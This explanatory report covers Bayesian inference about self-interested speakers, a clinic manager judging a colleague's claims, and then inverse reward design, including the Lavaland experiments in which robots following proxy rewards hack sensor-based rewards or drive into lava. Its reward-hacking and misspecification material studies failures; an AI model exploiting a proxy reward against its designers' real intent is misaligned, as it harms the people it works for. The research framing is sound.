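The products add up to 0.635, the overall chance of hearing "high". Dividing each product by 0.635 gives the last column, where the two rows with a high value add up to 72%. A manager certain of the colleague's candour would have reached 90%, so a 30% chance of self-interest removes nearly half of what the statement would have added.

When the colleague says "high", the probability that they are self-interested rises from 30% to 45%. Self-interested colleagues nearly always say "high", while candid ones say it only half the time, because half of them place a low value on the system.

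If the colleague says "low" instead, the four products are 0.035, 0.315, 0.0075 and 0.0075. The probability that the value is low is 88%, and the probability of self-interest falls to 4%.

### Explaining away

Before the colleague spoke, learning their motive would not have changed the manager's estimate of how much they valued the system. Once the colleague has said "high", it changes that estimate a lot. If the manager learns that the colleague is self-interested, only the bottom two rows of the table remain, and they are equally probable, so the probability of a high value drops from 72% to 50%. Similarly, if the manager learns from some other source that the value is high, the probability of self-interest falls from 45% to 31%. If the manager learns that the value is low, it rises to 80%.

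Druzdzel and Henrion, in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* (1993), give a test for when one cause explains away another. Write $H$ and $L$ for high and low value, and $S$ and $C$ for self-interested and candid. If value and motive are independent beforehand, self-interest explains away a statement $u$ as evidence of high value when

$$P(u \mid H,S)\,P(u \mid L,C) < P(u \mid H,C)\,P(u \mid L,S)$$

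For "high", the left side is 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 and the right side is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, so the condition holds. For "low", the left side is 0.045 and the right side is 0.005, so the effect reverses. A manager who hears "low" and then learns that the colleague is self-interested should *raise* the probability of a high value from 12% to 50%. Wellman and Henrion (1993) likewise point out in *Explaining 'explaining away'* that confirming one cause can increase belief in another.

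An overlooked third cause can also reverse the effect. Druzdzel and Henrion construct a case with three causes, in which any two explain each other away as long as the third is known. When the third is unknown and has a 50% chance of being present, confirming one of the others makes the remaining one more likely. So the manager may even adjust in the wrong direction if they forget a cause, such as an instruction from above to sound enthusiastic.

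The assumption that value and motive are independent also matters. Colleagues who care more also have more to gain, so suppose that half of those with a high value are self-interested but only a tenth of those with a low value are, which still makes 30% overall. "High" now raises the probability of a high value to 83% and the probability of self-interest to 51%. Learning the motive would not change the 83%, which is the same for candid and self-interested colleagues, so there is no explaining away in this case.

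### Statements against interest

In the main example, "low" moves the manager further than "high" does (88% against 72%). Self-interested colleagues say "low" only 5% of the time, whatever the truth, so a colleague who says it is almost certainly candid. Because "low" from a self-interested colleague isn't evidence either way, the word can't move the manager further here than it would from someone already known to be candid, which would give 90%.

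American courts use similar reasoning. The Federal Rules of Evidence, as amended to December 2024, make an exception to the ban on hearsay for "statements against interest" by people who can't testify. The statement must have been so contrary to the person's interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they *believed* it to be true. The rule therefore addresses the person's motive, but not whether they were mistaken. In criminal cases, a statement that exposes the speaker to criminal liability also needs corroborating circumstances.

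This extra condition seems sensible, because people sometimes have hidden reasons to say what appears to hurt them. A man may confess to protect his son. In the clinic, a colleague may play down the appointment system because they want the money to go to a friend's project. If self-interested colleagues said "low" 50% of the time instead of 5%, there would be only a 78% chance that the value was low after a colleague said so.

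A biased speaker can be more useful than a neutral one if their statements still depend on the truth. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, follows a model by Calvert in arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader about a policy in a way that a neutral adviser can't. Suppose an adviser says "high" 99% of the time when the value is high and 60% of the time when it is low. If this adviser says "low", the odds that the value is low are 40 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If a neutral adviser who is right 90% of the time says "low", the probability is only 90%. But when the biased adviser says "high", the probability that the value is high is just 62%, and the manager will usually hear "high".

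### The same claim again

If the colleague says "high" at every weekly meeting, the manager multiplies by the same likelihoods each time. After $n$ statements, the four products are $0.35 \times 0.9^n$, $0.35 \times 0.1^n$ and, for both self-interested rows, $0.15 \times 0.95^n$.

The manager could instead ask other people how much the colleague values the system. Suppose they know this as well as the colleague does, and each person's motive, whether candid or self-interested, is independent of the others'. A person of unknown motive says "high" with probability 0.915 if the value is high and 0.355 if it is low, so each new person who says "high" multiplies the odds that the value is high by about 2.6.

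| Times the manager hears "high" | One speaker: value is high | One speaker: self-interested | Separate speakers, independent motives: value is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 45% | 72% |
| 2 | 75% | 49% | 87% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 94% |
| 10 | 70% | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 54% | 93% | over 99.9% |

With one speaker, the second statement raises the manager's estimate a little, and further repetition lowers it. A candid colleague with a high value would go ten meetings without saying "low" only 35% of the time, compared with 60% for a self-interested one. So the longer a colleague goes without saying "low", the more this suggests self-interest, and a self-interested colleague's statements provide no evidence about the value.

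This fall depends on a candid colleague's errors being independent from week to week, and they may well not be. If the 10% stands for colleagues who are mistaken about their own values, they will make the same mistake every week. Ten statements of "high" then give 76% and a 34% chance of self-interest. So consistency alone should make a manager suspicious only if honest people in the same position would have wavered.

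If the colleague instead says "high" one week and "low" the next, the probability of a high value returns to 50%, but the probability of self-interest drops to 18%. This result again depends on how the model treats honest error. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) discusses a model by Bovens and Hartmann in which a reliable source never errs, so a single contradiction proves that the source is unreliable.

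### When several speakers share an interest

The 94% figure for three speakers requires that their motives are independent and that, given the value and their motives, no speaker's statement affects another's. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* describes the same condition in its model of reports in general, where one source's report does not affect another's.

In the clinic, the obvious people to ask are the colleague's teammates, but the two extra staff would lighten their workload too. If the three are either all candid or all self-interested, their agreement gives a posterior of 75%, the same as one colleague saying it three times, because the manager still has only one motive to judge.

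Even a small chance of a shared motive limits how confident the manager can be when people agree. Suppose there is a 10% chance that everyone the manager asks has the same motive, and that otherwise their motives are independent. If three people say "high", the probability that they are right is still 92%. But this probability peaks at 96% with seven people and then falls to 85% with fifty.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found the same pattern in police line-ups. Gunn and colleagues used experimental data in which witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52% of the time, and estimated that they would pick an innocent one 13% of the time. They then added a small chance that the line-up was biased, in which case each witness would pick the suspect with probability 0.9, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the prior probability of guilt is 50%, the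 probability of guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses unanimously pick the suspect. If one line-up in ten thousand is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses and is lower with ten than with three. Gunn and colleagues compare this to a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a court that unanimously found a defendant guilty of a capital crime had to acquit.

Agreement is stronger evidence when the speakers agree on something that a liar would be unlikely to invent. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) gives the example of two independent witnesses who tell the same unusual story. Each might seem to be making it up, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if both had invented the same story. In the clinic, anyone would say "it matters greatly". It is much better evidence if two teammates who haven't spoken to each other both mention the same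 weekend that the colleague spent fixing the booking software.

Agreement also changes how much the manager should trust each speaker. Suppose the manager starts with a 10% chance that the value is high. After one person says "high", the probability that this person is self-interested rises from 30% to 69%. It falls to 48% if two others independently agree, and to 31% with ten in agreement. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch describe this kind of U-shaped path, which Bovens and Hartmann's model predicts for trust in sources who report something unlikely.

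It helps to consult people whose interests differ. A receptionist from another team, who would rather have the money spent on new chairs, provides more information than a fourth teammate would. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) similarly recommends consulting several different bodies of testimony to control for bias.

### Two listeners and one statement

The results so far depend heavily on the 70% prior on candour. Suppose a trusting manager sets this prior at 90% and a suspicious one sets it at 10%, and both start with a 50% chance that the value is high. After the colleague says "high" once, the trusting manager puts that chance at 83% and the suspicious one at 52%. After ten such statements, they put it at 86% and 52%. Both managers have reasoned correctly from the same statements, and the repetition has not brought their estimates closer together.

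A statement against interest is more persuasive. If the colleague says "low", the trusting manager puts the probability of a low value at 90% and the suspicious one puts it at 71%, because "low" convinces even the suspicious manager that the colleague is probably candid. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* suggests that political polarisation may arise partly because partisans hear the same testimony but expect the other side's informants to be selfish.

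In this example, the two managers' estimates move in the same direction by different amounts. They can move in opposite directions if the managers think a self-interested speaker is more likely to say "high" when the value is low than when it is high. Suppose that self-interested colleagues say "high" 95% of the time in the first case but only 50% in the second, because those who care rely on the project's merits. On hearing "high", the trusting manager's estimate rises to 82% and the suspicious manager's falls to 38%.

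Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2013), in *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters*, use a model like this to explain why bad news about a candidate sometimes increases a supporter's enthusiasm. If a voter knows that a commentator has opposite political goals and is trying to sway trusting people, the commentator's attack on a candidate is a reason to like the candidate more. Psychologists often attribute this reaction to motivated reasoning. The model shows that the reaction can be rational, but it doesn't show that this inference is why voters react this way.

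One solution is to learn the prior on candour from evidence. *Interpretive Blindness* describes hierarchical models that do this. They assign probabilities to different beliefs about a source's reliability, then update those probabilities using the source's consistency, its record of correct predictions and its agreement with other sources. For example, two managers who start with priors of 90% and 10% could revise them by sharing what they know about what earlier applicants did with their budgets.

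### Why the pairs must stay together

After the first "high", the manager needs to keep the full table to start from next time. The overall figures, 72% for a high value and 45% for self-interest, are marginals: the probability of each value whatever the motive, and of each motive whatever the value. They leave out the connection between value and motive. If the manager later discovers that the colleague is self-interested, the full table gives a 50% chance of a high value, whereas treating the marginals as independent would still give 72%.

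The error grows as the colleague repeats the statement. A manager who restarts from the marginals each time reaches 83% after two statements of "high" and 99% after ten, when the correct figures are 75% and 70%. After ten statements, the shortcut also gives a 74% chance that the colleague is self-interested, so the manager is nearly certain of a claim that its only source would probably have made whether or not it was true.

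The order of statements also matters with the shortcut. One "high" and one "low" should leave the manager at 50%, but "high" followed by "low" gives 28%, while "low" followed by "high" gives 47%.

Merdes and colleagues found this shortcut in simulations of social networks using Olsson's model, in which agents revise their trust and their beliefs after every report. They say the only way to avoid it is to remember every past report and recompute from the original priors, which seems unrealistic for people. But if statements are independent given the value and the motive, as they are here, the manager can get exactly the same answer by carrying forward only the four numbers in the posterior column.

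A related mistake is to judge the speaker's credibility from a statement and then use the revised credibility to judge the same statement. In the example, this means raising the probability of self-interest to 45% before using "high" to infer the value, which gives 66% instead of 72%. Hsiaw and Cheng (2016), in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, call this "pre-screening" and show that it can produce lasting disagreement even between people with the same priors and the same information, if they encounter experts in a different order.

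### Methods of computation

With four pairs, the manager can compute the posterior by hand. Enumeration, listing every combination and applying Bayes' rule to each, is exact and remains practical for fairly large problems. *Rational vigilance* used it in its experiments, rounding benevolence to tenths and incentives to quarters.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of actions. The three-action simulation of the vigilance model has 64 combinations of rewards, and eleven possible levels of benevolence bring the total to 704. With ten actions, the total would be over 11 million.

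If the speakers' motives are independent, the manager can sum over each speaker's motive separately and multiply the results, as in the last column of the repetition table. With thirty speakers, two possible motives each, and one value that is high or low, this avoids going through more than two billion combinations.

Benevolence and most rewards are continuous, so enumeration needs a grid of points. A grid with $n$ points for each of $k$ unknowns has $n^k$ points, so nine points for each of nine unknowns make about 387 million. A particle filter replaces the grid with a sample of points, called particles. It multiplies each particle's weight by the likelihood of every new observation, so it spends most of its computing time on the sample instead of the whole space.

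Stanley and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated people choosing between payoffs, with one to nine unknowns. The particle filter's posteriors had a correlation above 0.993 with the grid's in every case, and the filter was typically orders of magnitude faster. But their smallest samples were 5% of the size of the grid, which is still 19 million points for nine unknowns. Much smaller samples are risky here because, after a colleague says "low", only 4% of the weight is on self-interest, and a filter that keeps redrawing a few dozen particles may lose that possibility and never recover it.

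Probabilistic programming languages take over most of the bookkeeping. The user writes down how the statement came about, and the language works backwards to the posterior. In WebPPL, which *Rational vigilance* also used, the main example is:

```
var model = function() {
  var high = flip(0.5)
  var candid = flip(0.7)
  var pSayHigh = candid ? (high ? 0.9 : 0.1) : 0.95
  condition(flip(pSayHigh))
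  return {high: high, candid: candid}
}
Infer({method: 'enumerate', model: model})
```

Here `flip(0.7)` is true with probability 0.7, and `condition` keeps only the cases in which the colleague says "high". The program returns all four pairs with their probabilities. Repeating the `condition` line represents the same colleague saying "high" again. To add a teammate, the manager would give that person their own `candid` variable if the two motives are independent, or have both people use the same variable if the motive is shared.

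## Treating a written reward function as evidence: inverse reward design

A robot that maximises whatever reward function it receives is a literal listener. It takes the numbers at face value, as a trusting manager would take "this matters greatly to me". *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the function as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as the definition of it. The paper compares the designer to the speaker in models of how people interpret language.

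In their example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot that has to reach a target quickly. She expects it to meet dirt paths and lawns, so she writes a reward function that favours speed and prefers dirt to grass. The robot then comes across lava. Alice never thought about lava, so her function gives it an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive straight into it. The function she wrote is the proxy reward, and it lacks the penalty for lava that she would have wanted.

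### The reward design problem

To infer the true reward function from the proxy, the robot needs a model of how Alice came to write the proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the reward design problem, which Singh, Lewis and Barto formulated earlier. It has four parts: the true reward function, the setting where the designer expects the robot to work, the proxies she could write, and a model of how the robot would behave under each proxy. Alice has to choose a proxy that makes the robot's behaviour in that setting score well on the true reward.

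Singh and colleagues studied robots with limited abilities, which sometimes do better with a proxy that differs from the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat the designer as limited. Inverse reward design (IRD) infers the true reward from the proxy and the setting.

Software now writes some reward functions. *RDA* (2026) restates the reward design problem for this case. A person gives an instruction in text or video, the system writes a reward function, and a score measures how well the resulting behaviour matches the instruction. This adds a second source of error, because the instruction may poorly describe what the person wants and the function may poorly capture the instruction. A listener would therefore need one speaker model for the instruction and another for the function.

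### The likelihood and its normalising constant

IRD as published assumes that rewards are linear. Each path $\xi$ that the robot could take has features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and a reward function is a list of weights $w$, one for each feature. The reward for a path is $w\cdot\phi(\xi)$. Write $w^*$ for the weights that Alice has in mind, $\tilde w$ for the weights she writes down and $\tilde M$ for the setting she designs for. The likelihood is

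$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[w^*\cdot\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

where $\pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)$ is the probability that the robot takes path $\xi$ when it follows the proxy. The expectation is therefore the *true* reward that the robot would collect, on average, by following the proxy in the setting Alice had in mind. The rationality parameter $\beta$ measures how good she is at designing rewards. The speaker in the vigilance model chooses words in the same way, by predicting what the listener will do after hearing them.

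Write $\tilde\phi$ for the average features that the robot produces under Alice's proxy. The posterior is

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^*\cdot\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*), \qquad \tilde Z(w^*) = \int \exp\big(\beta\, w^*\cdot\phi_{v}\big)\,dv$$

where $v$ runs over every proxy that Alice could have written and $\phi_v$ is the average features that the robot would produce under it. The robot can't leave out this normalising constant. Without it, a candidate that gave a high reward to every path would do well whatever Alice wrote. Dividing by $\tilde Z$ compares her proxy with the alternatives, as judged by the same candidate.

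The constant is hard to compute because there are usually infinitely many possible proxies, and finding $\phi_v$ for even one of them requires solving a planning problem to work out how the robot would behave. The constant also has a different value for each candidate $w^*$.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One draws a random sample of proxies, plans the robot's behaviour under each, and adds up the results, with the candidate itself included in the sample. The other replaces the integral over proxies with an integral over paths:

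$$Z(w) = \left(\int \exp(w\cdot\phi(\xi))\,d\xi\right)^{\beta}$$

This turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out how it would behave in $\tilde M$ under Alice's proxy, then infers her reward function as if she had demonstrated that behaviour $\beta$ times. The better she is at designing proxies, the larger $\beta$ is.

### A small lava case

Suppose Alice values reaching the target at 10, each dirt cell at −1 and each grass cell at −2. She values each lava cell at either −11 or −1, the same as dirt. The robot starts with a 20% probability that the value for lava is −11.

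On the map that Alice designed for, her proxy sends the robot to the target over six dirt cells. Both candidates give this path a reward of 10 − 6 = 4. They also give equal rewards to every other path, because none of them contains lava. The numerators and normalising constants are therefore the same for both candidates, so the likelihoods are equal and the probability that the penalty for lava is 11 stays at 20%. *Deep Safety*, the Future of Life Institute's report on the conference where the paper appeared, explains that a candidate that rewarded the robot for seeking out lava would have the same likelihood.

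This seems right for a designer who forgot about lava. But the same reasoning would apply if Alice had written "lava: −100". The robot learns from her proxy only through the behaviour it produces on the lava-free map, so a robot certain that she had that map in mind would ignore her explicit warning. Anyone who writes a penalty for lava has thought about lava, so the robot should conclude that it was wrong about the setting she had in mind.

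The robot now has to choose between two routes on a new map. The short route crosses three dirt cells and one lava cell, and the long route crosses eight dirt cells. The long route earns a reward of 2 under both candidates. The short route earns −4 if the penalty for lava is 11 and 6 if it is 1, so its expected reward is 4. A robot that maximises expected reward will therefore cross the lava, and would do so as long as the probability of the larger penalty is below 40%.

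Maximising expected reward is the same as planning with the average weights, so knowing about the uncertainty has not protected this robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine IRD with risk-averse planning. The robot samples candidates from its posterior and picks the path whose worst reward across the sample is highest. The short route's worst reward is −4, so the robot goes round.

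*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer method that learns from an expert's behaviour instead of a written reward function. In one experiment, a simulated agent could cut through a tile of unknown reward or go round it. When the planner used average rewards, cutting through was worth 8.0 and going round 5.2. When it subtracted two standard deviations from the average, the value of cutting through fell to 2.7 and the agent went round.

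Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that planning for the worst case makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things even when they are good, such as a giant pot of gold. The result also depends on how many candidate reward functions are sampled. If there were a 1% chance that lava was harmful, a sample of 100 candidates would have a 63% chance of including one that treats lava as harmful, compared with 18% for a sample of 20.

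### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method under four conditions in Lavaland, a grid on which a simulated robot moves in four directions. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass.

| Condition | What the reward function used | What went wrong on the test map |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | A separate indicator for each terrain, including lava | The proxy's weight on lava was arbitrary |
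| Reward hacking | Two sensors that agreed about terrain in training | Lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, with a linear reward fitted to 1,000 examples of safe terrain | Lava produced unfamiliar numbers, and so an arbitrary reward |
| Classifier features | The output of a classifier trained on grass, dirt and target | The classifier had to label lava as one of the three |

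The last two conditions are more realistic, since a designer who forgets that lava exists won't build a lava indicator. In both, the proxy gave +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.

The measure was the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. In the first two conditions, robots that used IRD and risk-averse planning reliably avoided the problems that robots following the proxy literally ran into. Results with raw observations were similar, even though nothing in the robot's input was labelled as lava. The classifier condition was much harder for every method, because the robot classified each cell before evaluating it and had a fair chance of mistaking at least one lava cell for the target.

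In a preliminary comparison, robots did much better when they took the worst case separately at each step than when they took it once for the whole path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this is because a whole-path worst case requires a single sampled candidate that gives a low reward to every terrain at once.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If the encoding gives one action features of zero, that action is worth zero under every candidate reward function, and the robot will choose it unless another action is better under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, including the starting position and the average features from training. The training average worked best, and it makes the robot fall back on something like its training behaviour when it is unsure.

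These are small simulations with simulated designers. The method has to solve planning problems during inference, which is slow in complex settings, and it needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. If the features had been the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no linear function of them would have described what Alice wanted.

### How much a fixed proxy can convey

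Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a reason to doubt that better inference from a proxy will be enough for very capable systems. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, they study agents that maximise a fixed reward function over outcomes, and prove that under certain conditions the function is safe only if it contains a prohibitive amount of information about the true reward. The required number of bits is at least the product of two factors. The first grows with the information needed to specify a safe outcome. The second is roughly the number of safe outcomes the designer has to list as back-ups, because any particular outcome will probably turn out to be unattainable. For a coding agent, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

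Their result covers reward functions that an agent learns from data as well as those that people write. It would therefore apply to an agent that maximised the average reward over an IRD posterior, since averaging adds no information about what the designer wants.

The main theorem assumes that knowledge about one outcome doesn't carry over to others at all. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of outcomes that share a reward, and argue that the requirement can remain just as large. Lavaland is at the opposite extreme, because a handful of weights determines the reward of every path. Human values are presumably somewhere in between, and the theorem is less worrying the closer they are to Lavaland.

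Marklund and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, that designers keep updating the proxy after the agent has started work. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes doing this with a method that trains an agent on a human-written proxy, asks a person to compare the agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy, and then corrects the proxy only where it gave too much reward. Like IRD, this method treats the proxy as an approximation worth keeping. But it relies on the person comparing honestly, and if that person is the designer, any motive that distorted the proxy can also distort the corrections.

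### Speech as reward design

*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* extends the idea from written reward functions to ordinary speech. The mushroom-foraging guide described earlier chooses words for their effect on the listener, just as Alice chooses weights for their effect on the robot, so the guide's words are also a proxy reward.

Speech differs from Alice's case because the guide may care about more than one setting. The guide can see the patch in front of the listener, but the listener may go on to other patches alone. Sumers and colleagues use a horizon $H$ for the number of patches that the guide has in mind, and give the guide the utility

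$$U(u \mid w, s, H) = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}}(u \mid s, w) + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{H}\Big)\,U_{\text{future}}(u \mid w)$$

$U_{\text{present}}$ is the reward that the listener can expect in the visible patch $s$ after hearing $u$, and $U_{\text{future}}$ is the average of this reward over all possible patches. In one simulated case, a guide with a short horizon steers the listener towards a spotted red mushroom in the visible patch. A guide with a long horizon says that green mushrooms are good, even though the patch has none, because colour matters most in the long run.

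A listener who knows $H$ can apply Bayes' rule to this speaker, and the result is equivalent to IRD. With $H = 1$, the visible patch corresponds to the training map, and the listener draws conclusions only about what matters there. A longer horizon adds the patches that the guide expects but can't see.

When the listener doesn't know the horizon, it can infer it together with the weights:

$$P(w \mid s, u) \propto \sum_H P(u \mid w, s, H)\,P(H)\,P(w)$$

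An instruction ("take the spotted red one") suggests a short horizon, and a description ("spotted ones are good") suggests a longer one.

Misjudging the horizon can be dangerous in the lava case. If Alice designed the reward function for one lava-free map, her not mentioning lava is no evidence about whether she minds it. If she designed it for everywhere the robot might ever go, she would have mentioned anything important, so the omission suggests that lava hardly matters. A robot that wrongly assumes a long horizon will therefore take her oversight as permission to cross lava. The same mistake made some listeners in the mushroom simulations do worse than literal ones.

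Sumers and colleagues tested the model on 2,772 statements from 99 participants, who acted as guides for tourists visiting one, two or four mushroom patches. Participants mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to those visiting more. The researchers then gave the statements to several simulated listeners and measured how well each would do across all possible patches. A listener who knew the true weights would average 1.75.

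| Listener | Average reward in future patches |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Assumes a horizon of 1 | 0.83 |
| Assumes a horizon of 4 | 0.91 |
| Knows the horizon | 0.93 |
| Infers the horizon | 0.94 |

The listener who inferred the horizon did slightly better than the one who knew it. The researchers had set the horizon by telling participants how many patches each tourist would visit, but participants didn't follow the theory exactly, and the listener who inferred the horizon could adjust for this. Assuming a fixed horizon lost some reward but still beat taking the statements literally. It was therefore less harmful here, where the guides had a mixture of horizons, than in the simulations.

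All of the benefit came from instructions, which gained 0.42 on average when interpreted this way, while descriptions lost 0.07. The speaker model has no penalty for false statements, so the modelled guide will call a feature "+2" when it is really "+1" if this helps the listener choose well. The simulated listener allowed for such exaggeration, but the participants nearly always told the truth. This supports adding an honesty penalty to a speaker model, and it shows that a listener can do worse by correcting for a distortion that isn't there.

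### What the wording adds

IRD uses only the behaviour that a proxy produces. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* shows that this discards useful evidence when the proxy is a sentence. For example, a customer might ask for "the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also the most expensive. The choice alone might suggest that the customer likes expensive flights, but the wording suggests that they care about the airline.

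The paper's speaker model mixes two reasons for choosing words:

$$P(u \mid r, F) = \alpha\,P_{\text{book}}(u \mid r, F) + (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{describe}}(u \mid r)$$

Here $r$ is the customer's reward function and $F$ is the set of flights on offer. The first term covers words that get the listener to book the right flight now, and the second covers words that describe the customer's preferences in general. The main experiments set $\alpha$ to 0.5.

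To test the model, the researchers paired online workers for a booking game. One player received a made-up set of preferences over eight features of flights, and described the flight they wanted from each set of three. The other player tried to book it, and earned more by learning the preferences than by asking again each time. The 813 games produced 2,568 statements, and the researchers kept the 91 highest-scoring games for evaluation.

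Each model then inferred the preferences and used them to pick the best flight in each of 1,000 new sets of three, where guessing would be right a third of the time. The full model was right 59.1% of the time. A version that used only the flight the customer meant scored 52.8%, and one that used only the wording as a description of preferences scored 57.8%. A listener who knew three of the eight preferences exactly and nothing about the rest would score 60.2%.

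The wording helped most at the start, because customers tended to mention their strongest preferences. In later rounds they often repeated the same ones, while each new choice of flight gave information about every feature. Similarly, a clinic manager might find a colleague's first description of what they care about informative, but after a few repetitions learn more from what the colleague chooses.

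### A designer with something to gain

Alice, the mushroom guide and the flight customer all want the listener to do well. Their messages are inaccurate because they overlooked something or were thinking only of the present case. A speaker who wants money from the listener may mislead them on purpose.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) draws a similar contrast between AI and economics. In economics, employees have desires of their own, so an employer has to design incentives for them. In AI, on this account, misalignment comes entirely from missing information, because anyone who could write down the correct reward function could program it in. But this assumes that the person writing the function wants the right outcome. If Alice is a contractor and someone else owns the robot, she may have desires of her own, and the owner has to design incentives for her as an employer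 does for an employee.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of design errors is simple, and leave systematic bias to future work. Self-interest is one source of such bias, and the joint reward from the vigilance model gives a way to include it. The derivation below is this report's own and has not been published or tested.

Let $w^*$ now be the owner's weights, $w_D$ the designer's own weights and $\lambda$ her benevolence towards the owner. She chooses a proxy for its effect on the joint reward, so the likelihood becomes

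$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, w_D, \lambda, \tilde M) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w_J\cdot\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w_J)}, \qquad w_J = \lambda w^* + (1-\lambda)\,w_D$$

At $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary IRD. For other values of $\lambda$, the proxy is evidence about $w_J$, and only the prior can separate the owner's interests from the designer's within $w_J$. In the version with pretend demonstrations, the demonstrator then partly serves her own interests.

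Suppose Alice earns a fee for each delivery, so she gains 6 whenever the robot takes the short route across the lava. As before, the short route gives the owner 4 more reward than the long one if the owner's true penalty for lava is 1, and 6 less if it is 11. Alice can write a proxy that ignores lava, which sends the robot across it, or one that penalises lava, which sends the robot round it. With $\beta = 1$ and the same 20% prior, the probabilities that the true penalty is 11 are as follows.

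| Alice's position | Her proxy ignores lava | Her proxy penalises lava |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for a map without lava | 20% | 20% |
| Knew about lava, $\lambda = 1$ | under 0.1% | 93% |
| Knew about lava, $\lambda = 0.5$, no fee | 1% | 67% |
| Knew about lava, $\lambda = 0.5$, fee worth 6 | 11% | 95% |
| Knew about lava, $\lambda = 0$, fee worth 6 | 20% | 20% |

If Alice knew about the lava and cares only about the owner, leaving it out of the reward function is strong evidence that it is harmless. If she is only partly benevolent, the omission is much weaker evidence, because she may have left the lava out for the sake of her fee. A lava penalty is more convincing when including it could lose her the fee, as with any statement against interest.

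The top and bottom rows are the same for different reasons. In the top row, nothing Alice wrote could have affected how the robot dealt with lava. In the bottom row, what she wrote could have, but the owner's interests played no part in her choice.

Alice's omission of lava can even be evidence that lava is harmful. Suppose she has no benevolence and earns her 6 from repairing the robot, so she gains from the lava route only if lava does damage. A proxy that ignores lava then raises, from 20% to 33%, the probability that lava causes the owner a loss of 11.

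The owner usually won't know whether Alice forgot the lava or left it out deliberately, and the proxy is only weak evidence either way. Suppose the owner initially thinks there is a 50% chance that she forgot, in which case she would certainly write no penalty, and a 50% chance that she knew, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and the original delivery fee. After seeing a proxy that ignores lava, the owner should lower the chance that she knew to 47%. If the owner then discovers that lava costs 11, that chance falls to 33%, because a partly benevolent designer who knew this would have penalised lava half the time.

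If Alice is self-interested, the robot also has reason to doubt her weights for the terrain she planned for. With an honest designer, the robot can rely on the weights for dirt and grass and be cautious only about lava. But a designer who earns a fee per delivery also gains from short cuts across the lawn, and may understate how much the owner minds about the grass. If the robot then uses training behaviour as its reference point, which worked best in Lavaland, it falls back on whatever suited Alice. The starting position may be a safer reference point here, since it makes an uncertain robot stay where it is.

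## Allowing for a speaker who expects to be doubted

The speaker in the vigilance model expects to be believed. A colleague who expects to be doubted will exaggerate more to compensate, so a manager who relies on the model will correct too little for the exaggeration.

Suppose colleagues rate how much a project matters to them in points, on a scale with no upper limit. One colleague wants the manager to believe a figure 10 points above the truth, but dislikes exaggerating. If they overstate by $x$ points and the manager ends up believing a figure $y$ points too high, their discomfort is $(y-10)^2 + x^2$. If the manager believes everything, $y = x$, and the colleague does best to overstate by 5. A vigilant manager therefore subtracts 5. But a colleague who expects this will overstate by 7.5, and one who expects the manager to subtract 7.5 will overstate by 8.75. The overstatements grow by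 smaller and smaller steps and approach 10. If the manager subtracts 10, the colleague does best to overstate by 10, and neither has a reason to change.

Game theorists call such a resting point an equilibrium. The speaker's policy (what they would say for each value they might have) is the best one given how the listener will interpret what they say, and the listener's beliefs follow from that policy by Bayes' rule.

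In this equilibrium the manager learns the exact truth, and the colleague gains nothing from exaggerating. But the colleague can't stop, because the manager would take an honest 60 to mean 50. The example simplifies a model of lying costs by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, which Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) describe in their survey *Strategic Information Transmission*. The model works only if the scale has no top. If it stopped at 100, the most devoted colleagues couldn't exaggerate enough, and the manager couldn't tell them apart.

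If the colleague doesn't mind exaggerating at all, the $x^2$ term disappears. The overstatement then keeps growing, from 10 to 20 to 30 and so on, so no equilibrium lets the manager recover the exact figure.

### When exaggeration costs nothing

Economists call statements "cheap talk" when the speaker loses nothing by making them, they commit nobody to anything, and nobody can check them. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in an earlier paper also called *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a speaker can convey through such statements.

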